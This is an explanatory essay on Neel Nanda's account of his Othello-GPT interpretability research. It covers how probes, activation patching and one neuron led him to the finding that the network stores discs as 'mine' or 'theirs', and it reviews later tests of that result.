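# Neel Nanda's "Othello-GPT: Reflections on the Research Process" as a case study in research method

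## Othello-GPT and the puzzle Nanda set out to solve

"Othello-GPT: Reflections on the Research Process" is a blog post that Neel Nanda published in March 2023. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. The post is the last of three about Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In the first, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports what he found inside the network. The second sets out questions for further work. In the third, he uses his research notes to explain how he reached the result, including what he tried without success and what he skipped. He wrote it because he wished more work showed the process of research as well as the product. He got the core results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, as a deliberate experiment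 in doing research fast. The post is his own reconstruction of that work, which he calls "somewhat stylised", and he admits that he cannot recall exactly how he came to one central idea.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

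Suppose black opens at E3. The white disc on E4 is then between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White answers at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 against the white one on D5, and D4 turns white. Then black plays C4, which traps D4 against the black disc on E4, and D4 turns black again. Someone who hears only "E3, D3, C4" has to work all of this out to know which moves are legal next. A single move can also flip discs at the far end of a line, and Nanda thinks the state of an Othello board is much harder to compute than that of a chess board.

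Li, Hopkins and colleagues built Othello-GPT to study a dispute about language models (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Some researchers hold that a network trained only to continue sequences can only memorise surface statistics, while others suspect that it may build an internal model of whatever produces the sequences. Othello offers a controlled test because the sequences are moves played on a board with known rules.

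Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each move in a game like a word in a sentence. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. (Nanda counts 61 because he includes a token for passing.) Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move from the moves so far, using 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. They gave it no rules or board layout, not even the fact that C4 and D4 are neighbours. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

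Memorisation cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. A version they trained on about 112,000 championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Nanda used the version trained on random games. Li and colleagues had released its weights along with their data and code, and he writes that the project would not have been possible without that release.

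For every move in the sequence, the transformer keeps a vector of 512 numbers called the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than the move itself. Eight layers, which Nanda numbers 0 to 7, then read the vector in turn, and each adds something to it.

A layer does this in two steps. First, its eight attention heads carry information between positions. At move 20, for example, a head gives each move so far a weight and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the vector at move 20. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with about 2,000 neurons works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and passes it through a non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of the neuron's fixed output vector is added to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score,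 called a logit, for each possible next move. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Every component adds its output to the same vector, so a researcher can separate the final vector into each component's contribution. The network has only eight layers, but games can last up to 60 moves, so it cannot replay a game move by move as a programmer would. If it tracks the board at all, it must work out the position after every move in parallel.

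### A board inside the network

Li and colleagues looked for such a board with probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately while the network under study stays fixed. Each probe's input was the residual stream at one move and one layer, and its task was to label a given square black, white or empty.

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three labels and picks the label with the highest sum. Its output is softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the residual stream and *W* holds the weights. The two-layer probe first computes intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. The extra step lets it express relations such as "one or the other but not both", which no single weighted sum can capture.

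The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 27.6% for a linear probe at the same layer of an untrained network, so training had made little difference. The best two-layer probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for its counterpart on the untrained network. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played. The linear probes must therefore have failed mostly at telling black from white.

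An accurate probe does not show that the network makes any use of the information. Li and colleagues therefore ran an intervention: they changed the network's activations on purpose and checked whether its predicted moves changed to match. Take a position with a white disc on E6, and suppose the researchers want the network to proceed as if that disc were black. They fed the residual stream at the latest move to the two-layer probe and measured how far its output lay from the board they wanted. Then they worked out in which direction to nudge each of the 512 numbers so as to reduce the gap, and took a small step that way, several times over:

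*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* is the gap between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, but it changes the activations instead of the weights. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly restored the old board. So the researchers repeated the edit after each remaining layer. Their best results came from edits at five successive layers.

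They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. The second set is the harder test because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board. The edit must have changed something the network uses to compute its moves.

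Kenneth Li explains the logic with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves, and after a while it starts to call legal moves of its own. Someone finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current board. This corresponds to the probe. A prankster then rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This corresponds to the intervention.

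The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), describes this study and a later one on Othello as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven language models and finds that they too learn the layout of the board. Nanda was already convinced that a network of this kind could develop a world model, but the form this one seemed to take bothered him.

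### Two readings of the same evidence

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda felt something was off because their methods seemed too powerful. Intuitively, he thought that anyone who really understands a network's internals should be able to read and change them with much simpler tools.

A powerful probe may do part of the computation itself. A large enough network used as a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game. It would give the right board every time but reveal nothing about Othello-GPT. A two-layer probe is much too weak for that, as its failure on the untrained network shows, but it might still carry out a last step. Othello-GPT might therefore store the colour of each disc in a non-linear form that its later layers use directly. Or it might store simpler, more natural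 properties linearly, and the probe might be combining them into black and white.

Nanda leaned towards the second possibility before he began, but he counted the interventions as moderate evidence for the first. If the probe had been computing the board itself, edits aimed at its output might not have changed the network's moves sensibly, but they did. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because gradient descent through a probe changes whatever the probe relies on. If the probe relied on simpler properties that the network also used, the same edits would have worked just as well. Nanda also distrusted the method itself, since such a strong optimiser can easily push activations far from the network's normal functioning.

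### What was at stake

Nanda's preference rested on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. A "feature" here is a property of the input that a network keeps track of. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas state the hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trace the idea, which predates transformers, to work on word vectors from 2013 in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the paper that grew out of Nanda's project. In a famous example from that line of research, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly "queen".

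Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later tightened the definition in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He calls a representation linear if its features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger as its vector grows longer. This definition allows a single feature to have more than one dimension. Olah made the change in response to work on multidimensional features, and he argues that the Othello evidence is relevant to this kind of linearity.

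One practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and a later component could then pick out any combination of them with a single multiplication. The hypothesis is also testable. If the network has computed a feature, a linear probe should find it, and if later layers use the feature, a change along that direction should change the output. In Othello-GPT, linear probes had apparently failed to find the features for black and white discs.

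Nanda writes that a truly non-linear board representation would have broken many of his beliefs about how a network's computation corresponds to its weights and activations, and would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so any linear reading of it splits exactly into a share for each head and each neuron, which lets a researcher trace where a piece of information came from. A non-linear reading does not split in this way. Olah takes a similar view of the general case, saying that without linearity it would be "back to the drawing board". Nanda therefore had a motive to find a linear representation, which is a reason to look closely at the tests that came after his first success.

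The answer was not obvious in advance. Nanda later learned that Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, had separately discussed the question with Olah. As Nanda understands it, Olah predicted on record that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a truly non-linear one. This account is second-hand, but Nanda thanks both men for comments on the work, and Wattenberg later co-wrote the follow-up paper.

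Olah was right. Nanda and colleagues report that Othello-GPT represents discs linearly as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move, so a disc that stays black switches label every turn.

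## The exploration, from dead ends to one informative neuron

Nanda knew nothing about Othello when he began, so he spent the first 30 to 60 minutes playing against the computer on the website eOthello. He admits he got carried away and could have stopped sooner, but the games gave him a feel for what the network has to track. For instance, captures along diagonals are common, and a single disc can change colour many times. He also learned that openings and endings are peculiar, and that players occasionally have to pass, which he could mostly ignore.

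Then he read Li and colleagues' code, loaded their games, and wrote functions to convert a list of moves into a board and its legal moves. For simplicity, he threw out games that included passes or ended before move 60. He packed 4.5 million games into one array, although 10,000 would have been more than enough, and saved the network's activations on 100 games for reference. He also wrote plotting tools, including an animated board that took a lot of time to debug. In hindsight, he would have left some of this until he knew what he needed.

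Nanda's plots label the squares A0 to H7. The letter gives the row, from the top down, and the digit gives the column, starting with 0 at the left. C0 is the leftmost square of the third row, and D1 is one step diagonally down and to the right.

With the tools in place, Nanda had no clear next step. His main idea was to work out how one of Li and colleagues' two-layer probes extracted the board state. That would have addressed the puzzle directly, but it looked like a lot of trouble. He decided to start from the logits instead, because he already knew what they meant.

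### Starting from the logits

Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, the logit for a move *m* is also a sum, with one term for each component:

logit(*m*) = *c*₁·*u*ₘ + *c*₂·*u*ₘ + *c*₃·*u*ₘ + …

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the vectors that the components added, and *u*ₘ holds the final matrix's weights for that move. (The network also rescales the final vector just before this step, but the method treats the scale as fixed.) Direct logit attribution means computing each of these terms. A large positive term means that the component directly raised the move's score. The method misses any effect a component has through later components.

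Nanda fed in an arbitrary game and computed the terms for each layer at a few moves. The layer 5 and 6 MLPs and the layer 7 attention heads mattered a lot, and the rest mattered less. He had expected the layer 7 MLP to be the obvious place to start, because only the logits come after it, but it was not among the important parts.

He then tried to check this more systematically, which was awkward because an Othello position has several legal moves and their number varies. He compared the average attribution for legal moves with the average for illegal ones, but most illegal moves are obviously illegal, so the averages aren't very informative about the close cases. He also compared the extremes of the two groups, which can mislead because the maximum of a large set is high even for random noise. Both measures supported his first impression. Layer 7 behaved very differently at the first and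 last moves, and he chose to ignore that.

Next he split the attention layers into their separate heads and plotted which earlier moves each head attended to. He looked for interesting patterns in the plots but found nothing useful. He thinks he struggled because he knew how to reason about a board and its legal moves, but not about a list of past moves.

In these plots, some heads attended only to moves of the same parity as the current one, so at move 20 they attended to moves 18, 16, 14 and so on. Nanda calls this his first hint of what was going on, but says he did not notice it at the time.

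Since the players alternate, moves of the same parity belong to the same player. A head of this kind looks at black's moves after black has played and at white's moves after white has played. If the network tracked black and white, heads that pick out black's moves on every turn would be more likely. Nanda and colleagues later reported that some heads attend only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves. They list two "my" heads and three "your" heads in the first layer. They take the alternation as a further sign that the network computes the board in terms of mine and yours.

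Jim Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, finds that most of the network's attention heads belong to one of these two kinds, an observation he credits to Hazineh and colleagues. He proposes that the heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, with the most weight on moves where the disc flipped. If nobody flips a disc, its label alternates between "mine" and "theirs" with each move. A head applies the same transformation to everything it reads, so it can only translate the labels correctly if the moves it reads all have the same parity.

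Maar tested the idea by keeping only a few directions of the residual stream, such as those for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", and checking what the attention layers then wrote about each disc. This matched the real output about 82% of the time, and he considers his account a rough approximation. The attention patterns Nanda gave up on did contain part of the answer, but the people who later interpreted them already knew to think in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

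### Changing a single move

On any one input, many parts of a network are active for different reasons, and it is hard to isolate one of them. Activation patching addresses this by using two nearly identical inputs. The researcher runs the network on both, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Most of the network's activity is the same in both runs, so any change should come from the one detail that differs.

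Nanda wanted to trace how the network computes the board by comparing two games with similar boards that differed in a few key moves. He could not find a good way to make such a pair, because changing an early move changes the rest of the game and can make later moves illegal. So he settled for changing only the most recent move.

He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game, which ended with a disc at H0, and made a second version that ended at G0. In the original game C0 was a legal next move, and in the altered game it was illegal. Researchers call the original the clean input and the altered version the corrupted input. The C0 logit was high on the clean input and low on the corrupted one, so it could serve as the measure of an activation's effect:

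recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the C0 logit in one of the runs. A recovery of 1 means a clean activation, copied into the corrupted run, brought the logit back up to its clean value, and 0 means it changed nothing. The experiment addresses only how the network uses the fact that the last move was G0 and not H0 to decide that C0 is illegal. Nanda accepted this narrow scope because he preferred understanding something specific well to aiming for a broad picture with no idea where to begin.

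He patched whole layers first. The MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, the attention heads of layer 7 and the MLP of layer 4 mattered a little, and he could ignore everything else. He still expected attention to be easier to understand than MLPs, so he compared each head's attention pattern across the two runs. He again saw nothing interesting, but when he looked back at the plot, he could see alternating bands, the same parity clue as before.

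Then he computed every neuron's direct logit attribution to C0 and compared it between the clean and corrupted runs. Most neurons were irrelevant and about ten mattered a lot, which he considered massive progress. Two of the ten were in layer 7 and almost exactly cancelled each other out, at +2.43 and −2.47.

This result led him on a tangent about neurons in general. He averaged each neuron's activation over the middle moves of 100 games and found some very large outliers, mostly in layers 6 and 7. Many of the most active neurons seemed to raise or lower the score of just one move. He had no particular goal, and after a while he lost momentum and went back to patching.

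Nanda patched individual heads, and one in layer 7 stood out, but it was a dead end. He then turned to the network's roughly 16,000 neurons. These were too many to patch one at a time, so he chose those whose activations differed most between the two runs. He patched them in both directions, and the two directions gave very different results.

In the first test, Nanda copied corrupted activations into the clean run, one neuron at a time. If the network depended on a neuron, this should lower the C0 logit. No single neuron turned out to be necessary, although some in layer 7 had a small effect. This did not surprise him much, because one neuron is a small part of the network, and Li and colleagues had trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

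In the second test, Nanda copied clean activations into the corrupted run, which shows whether a single neuron can restore the right answer while everything else stays corrupted. Several neurons mattered, and neuron 1393 of layer 5 (L5N1393) recovered 75% of the C0 logit by itself. If he had run only the first test, he would have had little reason to look at this neuron. However, the 75% comes from one pair of games, and he chose the neuron because it had a large effect there, so the figure does not show how much L5N1393 matters in general.

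Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later removed whole groups of neurons and also found a lot of redundancy. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose a line of three squares that makes the move legal, such as an empty square, an opponent's disc and one's own disc on a diagonal. They identified the neurons that respond to that line and set them all to zero. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases, compared with 9% when the same move was legal because of a different line. So the neurons contribute to the prediction, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model also uses other mechanisms, which they have not found.

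### Reading neuron L5N1393

Nanda dropped his other plans to work out why this one neuron had such a large effect. Its recovery was well above its direct logit attribution, so it had to be acting partly through later layers. He compared three runs: the clean one, the corrupted one, and the corrupted one with L5N1393 patched to its clean value. The layer 7 MLP hardly mattered in the first two runs but did in the third. Both the clean and corrupted runs had a dominant neuron there that strongly lowered the C0 logit, and the patch weakened this effect. Nanda guessed that the layer was compensating for missing parts as a result of dropout. He decided this was not very interesting and moved on to the neuron itself.

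He started with direct logit attribution again. The neuron's output strongly raised the logit for C0 and slightly raised the one for D1.

To find out what makes the neuron fire, he looked at its maximum activating examples, the positions where its activation is highest. He first considered searching tens of thousands of games for the true maxima, but decided this would be a headache and probably unnecessary. Instead, he used 50 games he had already run through the network. Those gave him 3,000 positions, and he kept the top 1%, or 30.

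Nanda looked at a few of the 30 boards by eye, then averaged all of them in three ways. The first average recorded how often each square was occupied. The second counted a black disc as 1, a white disc as −1 and an empty square as 0. The third used the same numbers but reversed the signs on every other move, so that they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. He was stuck on the reversal for a while before realising he could multiply by an alternating list of 1s and −1s.

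An average near 0 is ambiguous, because the square may always be empty or may hold black and white equally often. The occupancy average helps to tell these apart. In the turn-based average, D1 was exactly 1 and E2 was exactly −1, which is only possible if all 30 boards agree. With Nanda's signs, 1 turned out to mean an opponent's disc, so D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine" in all 30 positions.

These squares lie on a diagonal with C0. L5N1393 seemed to detect when C0 was empty, D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine". In that position, a disc placed on C0 traps the opponent's disc on D1, so the move is legal, which fits the neuron's strong effect on the C0 logit. The geometry also suggests why the change from H0 to G0 made C0 illegal. The opponent could have flipped E2 by playing G0, along the diagonal through F1, but not by playing H0.

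The pattern also explains when the neuron fires. Suppose D1 is white and E2 is black for several moves in a row. The neuron fires on black's turns, when D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", but not on white's turns, when the labels swap. In another game the colours may be reversed, and then the neuron fires on white's turns. Someone who labels the discs black and white therefore sees the neuron switch on and off every move, on different turns in different games.

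### The idea about turns

Nanda looked at the maximum activating examples of a few more neurons, choosing from the ten largest in each layer. Some of these also showed a clear pattern when he averaged the boards in terms of whose turn it was, but not in terms of black and white. This suggested that the network's computation depends on which player moves next. He thought of the two sides as the "next" and "previous" player, and Chris Olah later pointed out that "mine" and "theirs" was a cleaner way to put it.

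Nanda had just decided to investigate a neuron in layer 6 when he wrote in his notes, "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He also guessed that the network does not represent pieces as black or white, and that training a probe across all moves breaks things in a way that only something non-linear can repair.

A little algebra shows why this would happen. For an occupied square, let *r* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

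colour = *t* × *r*

If the network stores *r* along a direction, a linear probe can read it easily. But a probe trained to classify squares as black or white must compute the product. A linear probe can't do this, because weights that give the right answer on black's turns give the opposite answer on white's. A two-layer probe can compute the product by checking whether two yes-or-no properties agree, and Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' probe did this. That would also explain why their linear probes failed on color but not on whether a square is occupied, which doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

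He says he does not recall exactly how he came to reverse the signs, but he thinks it was a combination of two observations. A plot showed that L5N1393 fired on alternate turns within each game, but on different turns in different games. Some of the top examples also had black on D1 and white on E2, while others had the reverse. His accounts differ slightly on the order of events. In the third post, he finds the neuron through patching and notices the alternation while studying it. In the first, he notices that some neurons fire every other move and finds L5N1393 by investigating further. The evidence is the same in both accounts, but it is somewhat unclear which observation led to which.

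Nanda's instinct was to examine many more neurons and test the idea properly. Instead he went straight to training a linear probe, partly because he was late for work.

Nanda left L5N1393 only partly explained. Its small positive effect on D1 makes little sense if it fires when an opponent's disc is on D1, since nobody can play on an occupied square. The 30 boards also show only what is present when the neuron fires most strongly, not whether it fires whenever the pattern is present. To check this, he plotted separate histograms of the neuron's activation for many positions with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations, so the pattern alone is not enough to produce a high activation. He suspected that the neuron detects something more specific, and said he would love to see someone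 finish the analysis.

Singh and colleagues have since built a tool for this kind of question, and one of their examples searches for neurons that respond to exactly this pattern. They trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, so neurons with readable rules were not rare in that layer. The trees can also pick up extra conditions of the kind Nanda suspected, although Singh and colleagues warn that the trees may miss rules with five or more conditions.

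## The linear probe, its shortcuts and the tests that followed

Nanda set out to test whether a linear probe for black and white discs would fail over a whole game but succeed on one player's turns alone, as it should if Othello-GPT stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs".

### Why the old linear probes failed

Take one occupied square, with *r* for mine or theirs and *t* for the player to move, as before. There are four cases.

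| To move | Disc | *t* | *r* | Colour = *t* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose a linear probe can read both *r* and *t*. It computes the score *ar* + *bt* + *c* with fixed weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and labels the disc black if the score is positive. To label both black discs correctly, it needs *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives 2*c* > 0, so *c* must be positive. To label both white discs correctly, it needs −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives 2*c* < 0, so *c* must be negative. Since *c* can't be both, no weights label all four discs correctly. This is the XOR problem, named after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

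On black's turns, *t* is always 1 and the colour is *r*, so a linear probe works. On white's turns, the same probe works with its sign reversed.

The argument assumes that the network has not multiplied *r* and *t* and stored the result along a separate direction. If it had, Li and colleagues' linear probes could have read black and white directly, so the probes' failure suggests that it had not.

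### Training the probe

Nanda had never trained a probe before, and he expected standard pitfalls. For example, corner squares are empty in most positions, so a probe can score well on them by always predicting "empty". He also knew he should set up good controls, but he decided to go ahead without resolving these issues first.

Nanda trained three linear probes with the labels black, white and empty, one on black's turns, one on white's turns and one on all moves. Relabelling every disc as mine or theirs and training one probe on all moves would have been the direct test, but it seemed more annoying to code. He read the residual stream after layer 6 because that felt late enough to be safe and he didn't want to spend time finding the best layer. He guessed the optimiser, AdamW, and its settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 100.

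He also left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved strangely. On the first move, for example, the residual stream vector was about 20 times as long as on any other. He used four million games, though he thinks far fewer would have been enough, and he didn't try to speed up the training. He tracked its progress using the overall loss and the loss on one arbitrary square.

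The code had no bugs on the first long run, and the training curves clearly showed that the probes worked. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own player's turns.

This result alone does not show that the network uses relative colour. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the probe would do well whichever of the two the network stored. A more telling test was to apply the probe for black's turns to white's turns. If the network stored absolute colour, the probe should work unchanged, but if it stored relative colour, its answers should be swapped. The answers were swapped, and with the labels exchanged, the probe worked fairly well on white's turns, though less well in the corners. For each square, Nanda also subtracted each probe's direction for white from its direction for black, and the results for the two probes were nearly exact opposites.

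The probe also worked well at layer 4, though Nanda had not trained it there, and less well at layers 3 and 7. He scored it only on the middle moves of 100 games, which he notes made his task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues', since he believes they used whole games. In hindsight, he thinks a single probe with relabelled discs would have been cleaner.

### The first edits

To check whether the network uses this information, Nanda took the black-minus-white direction for a square from the probe for black's turns and scaled it to length 1. If *d* is this direction and *x* the residual stream, then *x*·*d* is a single number, the coordinate of *x* along *d*. His edit replaces that coordinate and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

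*x*′ = *x* − (1 + *s*)(*x*·*d*)*d*

The edit multiplies the coordinate by −*s*. With the scale *s* set to 1, this reverses the sign, which should turn "mine" into "theirs".

Nanda couldn't think of a principled way to test this on many games, so he tried what he considered the dumbest possible version. He reversed the sign for one square, at one move, after layer 4. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues had needed repeated gradient steps at several layers to get this effect.

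Later attempts went less smoothly. Nanda tried scales from 0 to 16 and found that the choice mattered a fair bit. The first time the edit didn't really work, he got good results by moving it to layer 3. He also flipped two discs at once, on F5 and F6, which should have made G6 illegal, but the effect was weaker and more fragile.

Even after successful edits, the model gave newly legal moves lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had a log probability of around −2 and illegal ones around −11. He argues that getting a move from −11 to −4 is still a major effect. That raises the move's probability from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 55, compared with roughly 1 in 7 for an ordinary legal move.

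He says he did not cherry-pick these examples and that they were the first few he tried. But he considers the interventions the weakest part of his investigation, because he had only case studies and had to adjust the settings. Successes are easier to find if a researcher can choose a new scale or layer when an edit fails, and he had not measured how often one fixed setting would work. He could have measured this with Li and colleagues' benchmark, which he listed as future work. He also suspected that scaling the existing coordinate was a mistake and that setting it to a constant size would work better.

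### An error in the "blank" directions

Nanda also made a "blank" direction for each square by subtracting half of each colour's direction from the probe's direction for empty. He then took the layer 4 neurons whose activations varied most and compared the vectors they add to the residual stream with the blank directions. In the draft graph, each neuron seemed dedicated to computing that one particular square was blank. He was excited and thought it would make a great graph for the post.

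On reflection, the result was odd, because a square never becomes empty again once someone plays on it. To tell whether a square is empty, the network only has to check whether that move appears in the list of moves. A single attention layer could probably do this, so there was no obvious reason for neurons in layer 4 to compute it.

Nanda found that the blank directions largely matched the directions that the final matrix uses to produce the logits. A move can only be legal if its square is empty, so a high score for a move is good evidence that the square is blank. By layer 6 the residual stream already contains much of the information about legal moves, and the probe had probably learned to use it as a shortcut. The neurons matched the logit directions even more closely than they matched the blank directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 to 0.9, so they were probably raising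 the scores of moves. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Nanda leaves open a second explanation for the overlap, that the network itself uses the information that a square is blank to raise the score of the move there.

Later measurements support his doubts about the graph. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads, compared with 76.8% just before them, so the network had this information long before layer 4. The error also shows a risk of training a probe at a late layer. Even if the probe is very accurate, its direction can mix the property of interest with something the network computes from it.

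### The systematic test

Nanda and colleagues replaced most of these shortcuts in a paper published in September 2023. Andrew Lee ran all the experiments, so the result no longer depended on Nanda's code. Lee trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 3.5 million games, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" on every move, and tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

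| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of each square at each move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With relative labels, the linear probe did slightly better than the two-layer probe did with absolute labels, so it is hard to argue that the two-layer probe had found something a linear probe could not. The linear probe's accuracy reached 99% by layer 4, which fits Nanda's impression that the model's representation of the board was complete by then.

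For the edits, the paper used the benchmark that Nanda had put off. The method was also simpler than his. To change a square to a given state, Lee added the probe's direction *p* for that state, multiplied by a strength α:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

The score is the average number of errors over 1,000 cases, as in Li and colleagues' study. The paper also includes a test that Li and colleagues did not run, in which the edit erases a disc instead of flipping it.

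| Edit | No intervention | Gradient method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods work about equally well for flipped discs. More importantly, adding one vector achieves what previously required an optimiser.

However, Lee added the vector at every layer, while Nanda's first edit changed only one. When the researchers varied which layers they edited, the network changed its predictions only if they edited enough layers. They suspect that later layers partly restore the old board, as in Li and colleagues' edits. The benchmark therefore confirms that Nanda had found the right directions, but it doesn't show that a single edit after layer 4 is generally enough.

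The paper also found a limit to the board's role. For each position, the researchers looked for the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right. They also applied the final matrix at every layer to find where the top predictions first matched the legal moves exactly. If the network reads the moves from the board, the board should be complete first. But from around move 30, the legal moves were sometimes complete at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those needed to make each legal move playable.

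One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to positions after move 30 left an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network still uses the board at this stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms work side by side, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game, and Nanda had left part of that stage out of his first test.

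### How the result stands

Nanda and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. Absolute colour is still a non-linear function of what the network stores, while relative colour is a linear one. They compare this to a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the squared distance between two objects. That neuron could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In Othello, relative colour is the more useful choice because it leads to edits that work.

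One remaining question was what the linear probe's 75% on absolute colour meant. It could have been a sign that the network stores some of that information linearly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a "floor", which is the accuracy that a simple summary of the moves can reach without the network. The richest summary recorded whether someone had played on each square, which player it was and how long ago, but ignored all flips. Garg then measured how much of the gap between this floor and perfect accuracy a probe closed:

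share recovered = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For absolute colour, the floor was 80% and the linear probe reached only 74%, so disc placement alone can account for its score. For relative colour, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, recovering 92% of the gap. Garg also gave a linear probe both the summary and the network's activations. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for absolute colour, but it raised accuracy for relative colour by 18 percentage points. The linear representation therefore includes the effects of flips, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board. The 92% figure depends on the summary used, and Garg notes that a summary with rough rules for flips would raise the floor and lower that figure.

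The finding also holds beyond this one network. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) retrained the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits with their directions. For *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same size on games with altered rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked there too. In networks trained on two games at once, directions from one game's probe could edit the other game's board almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. But Chawla and colleagues also edited all eight layers at once, and they leave single-layer edits as an open question.

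A linear probe represents the board with 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed that these directions can be built from a shared set of vectors for squares and another for states, with 99% accuracy and little more than half as many parameters. Their edits based on either kind of probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, which had been fragile in Nanda's trials. However, they tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, and they do not claim that the network itself uses this structure.

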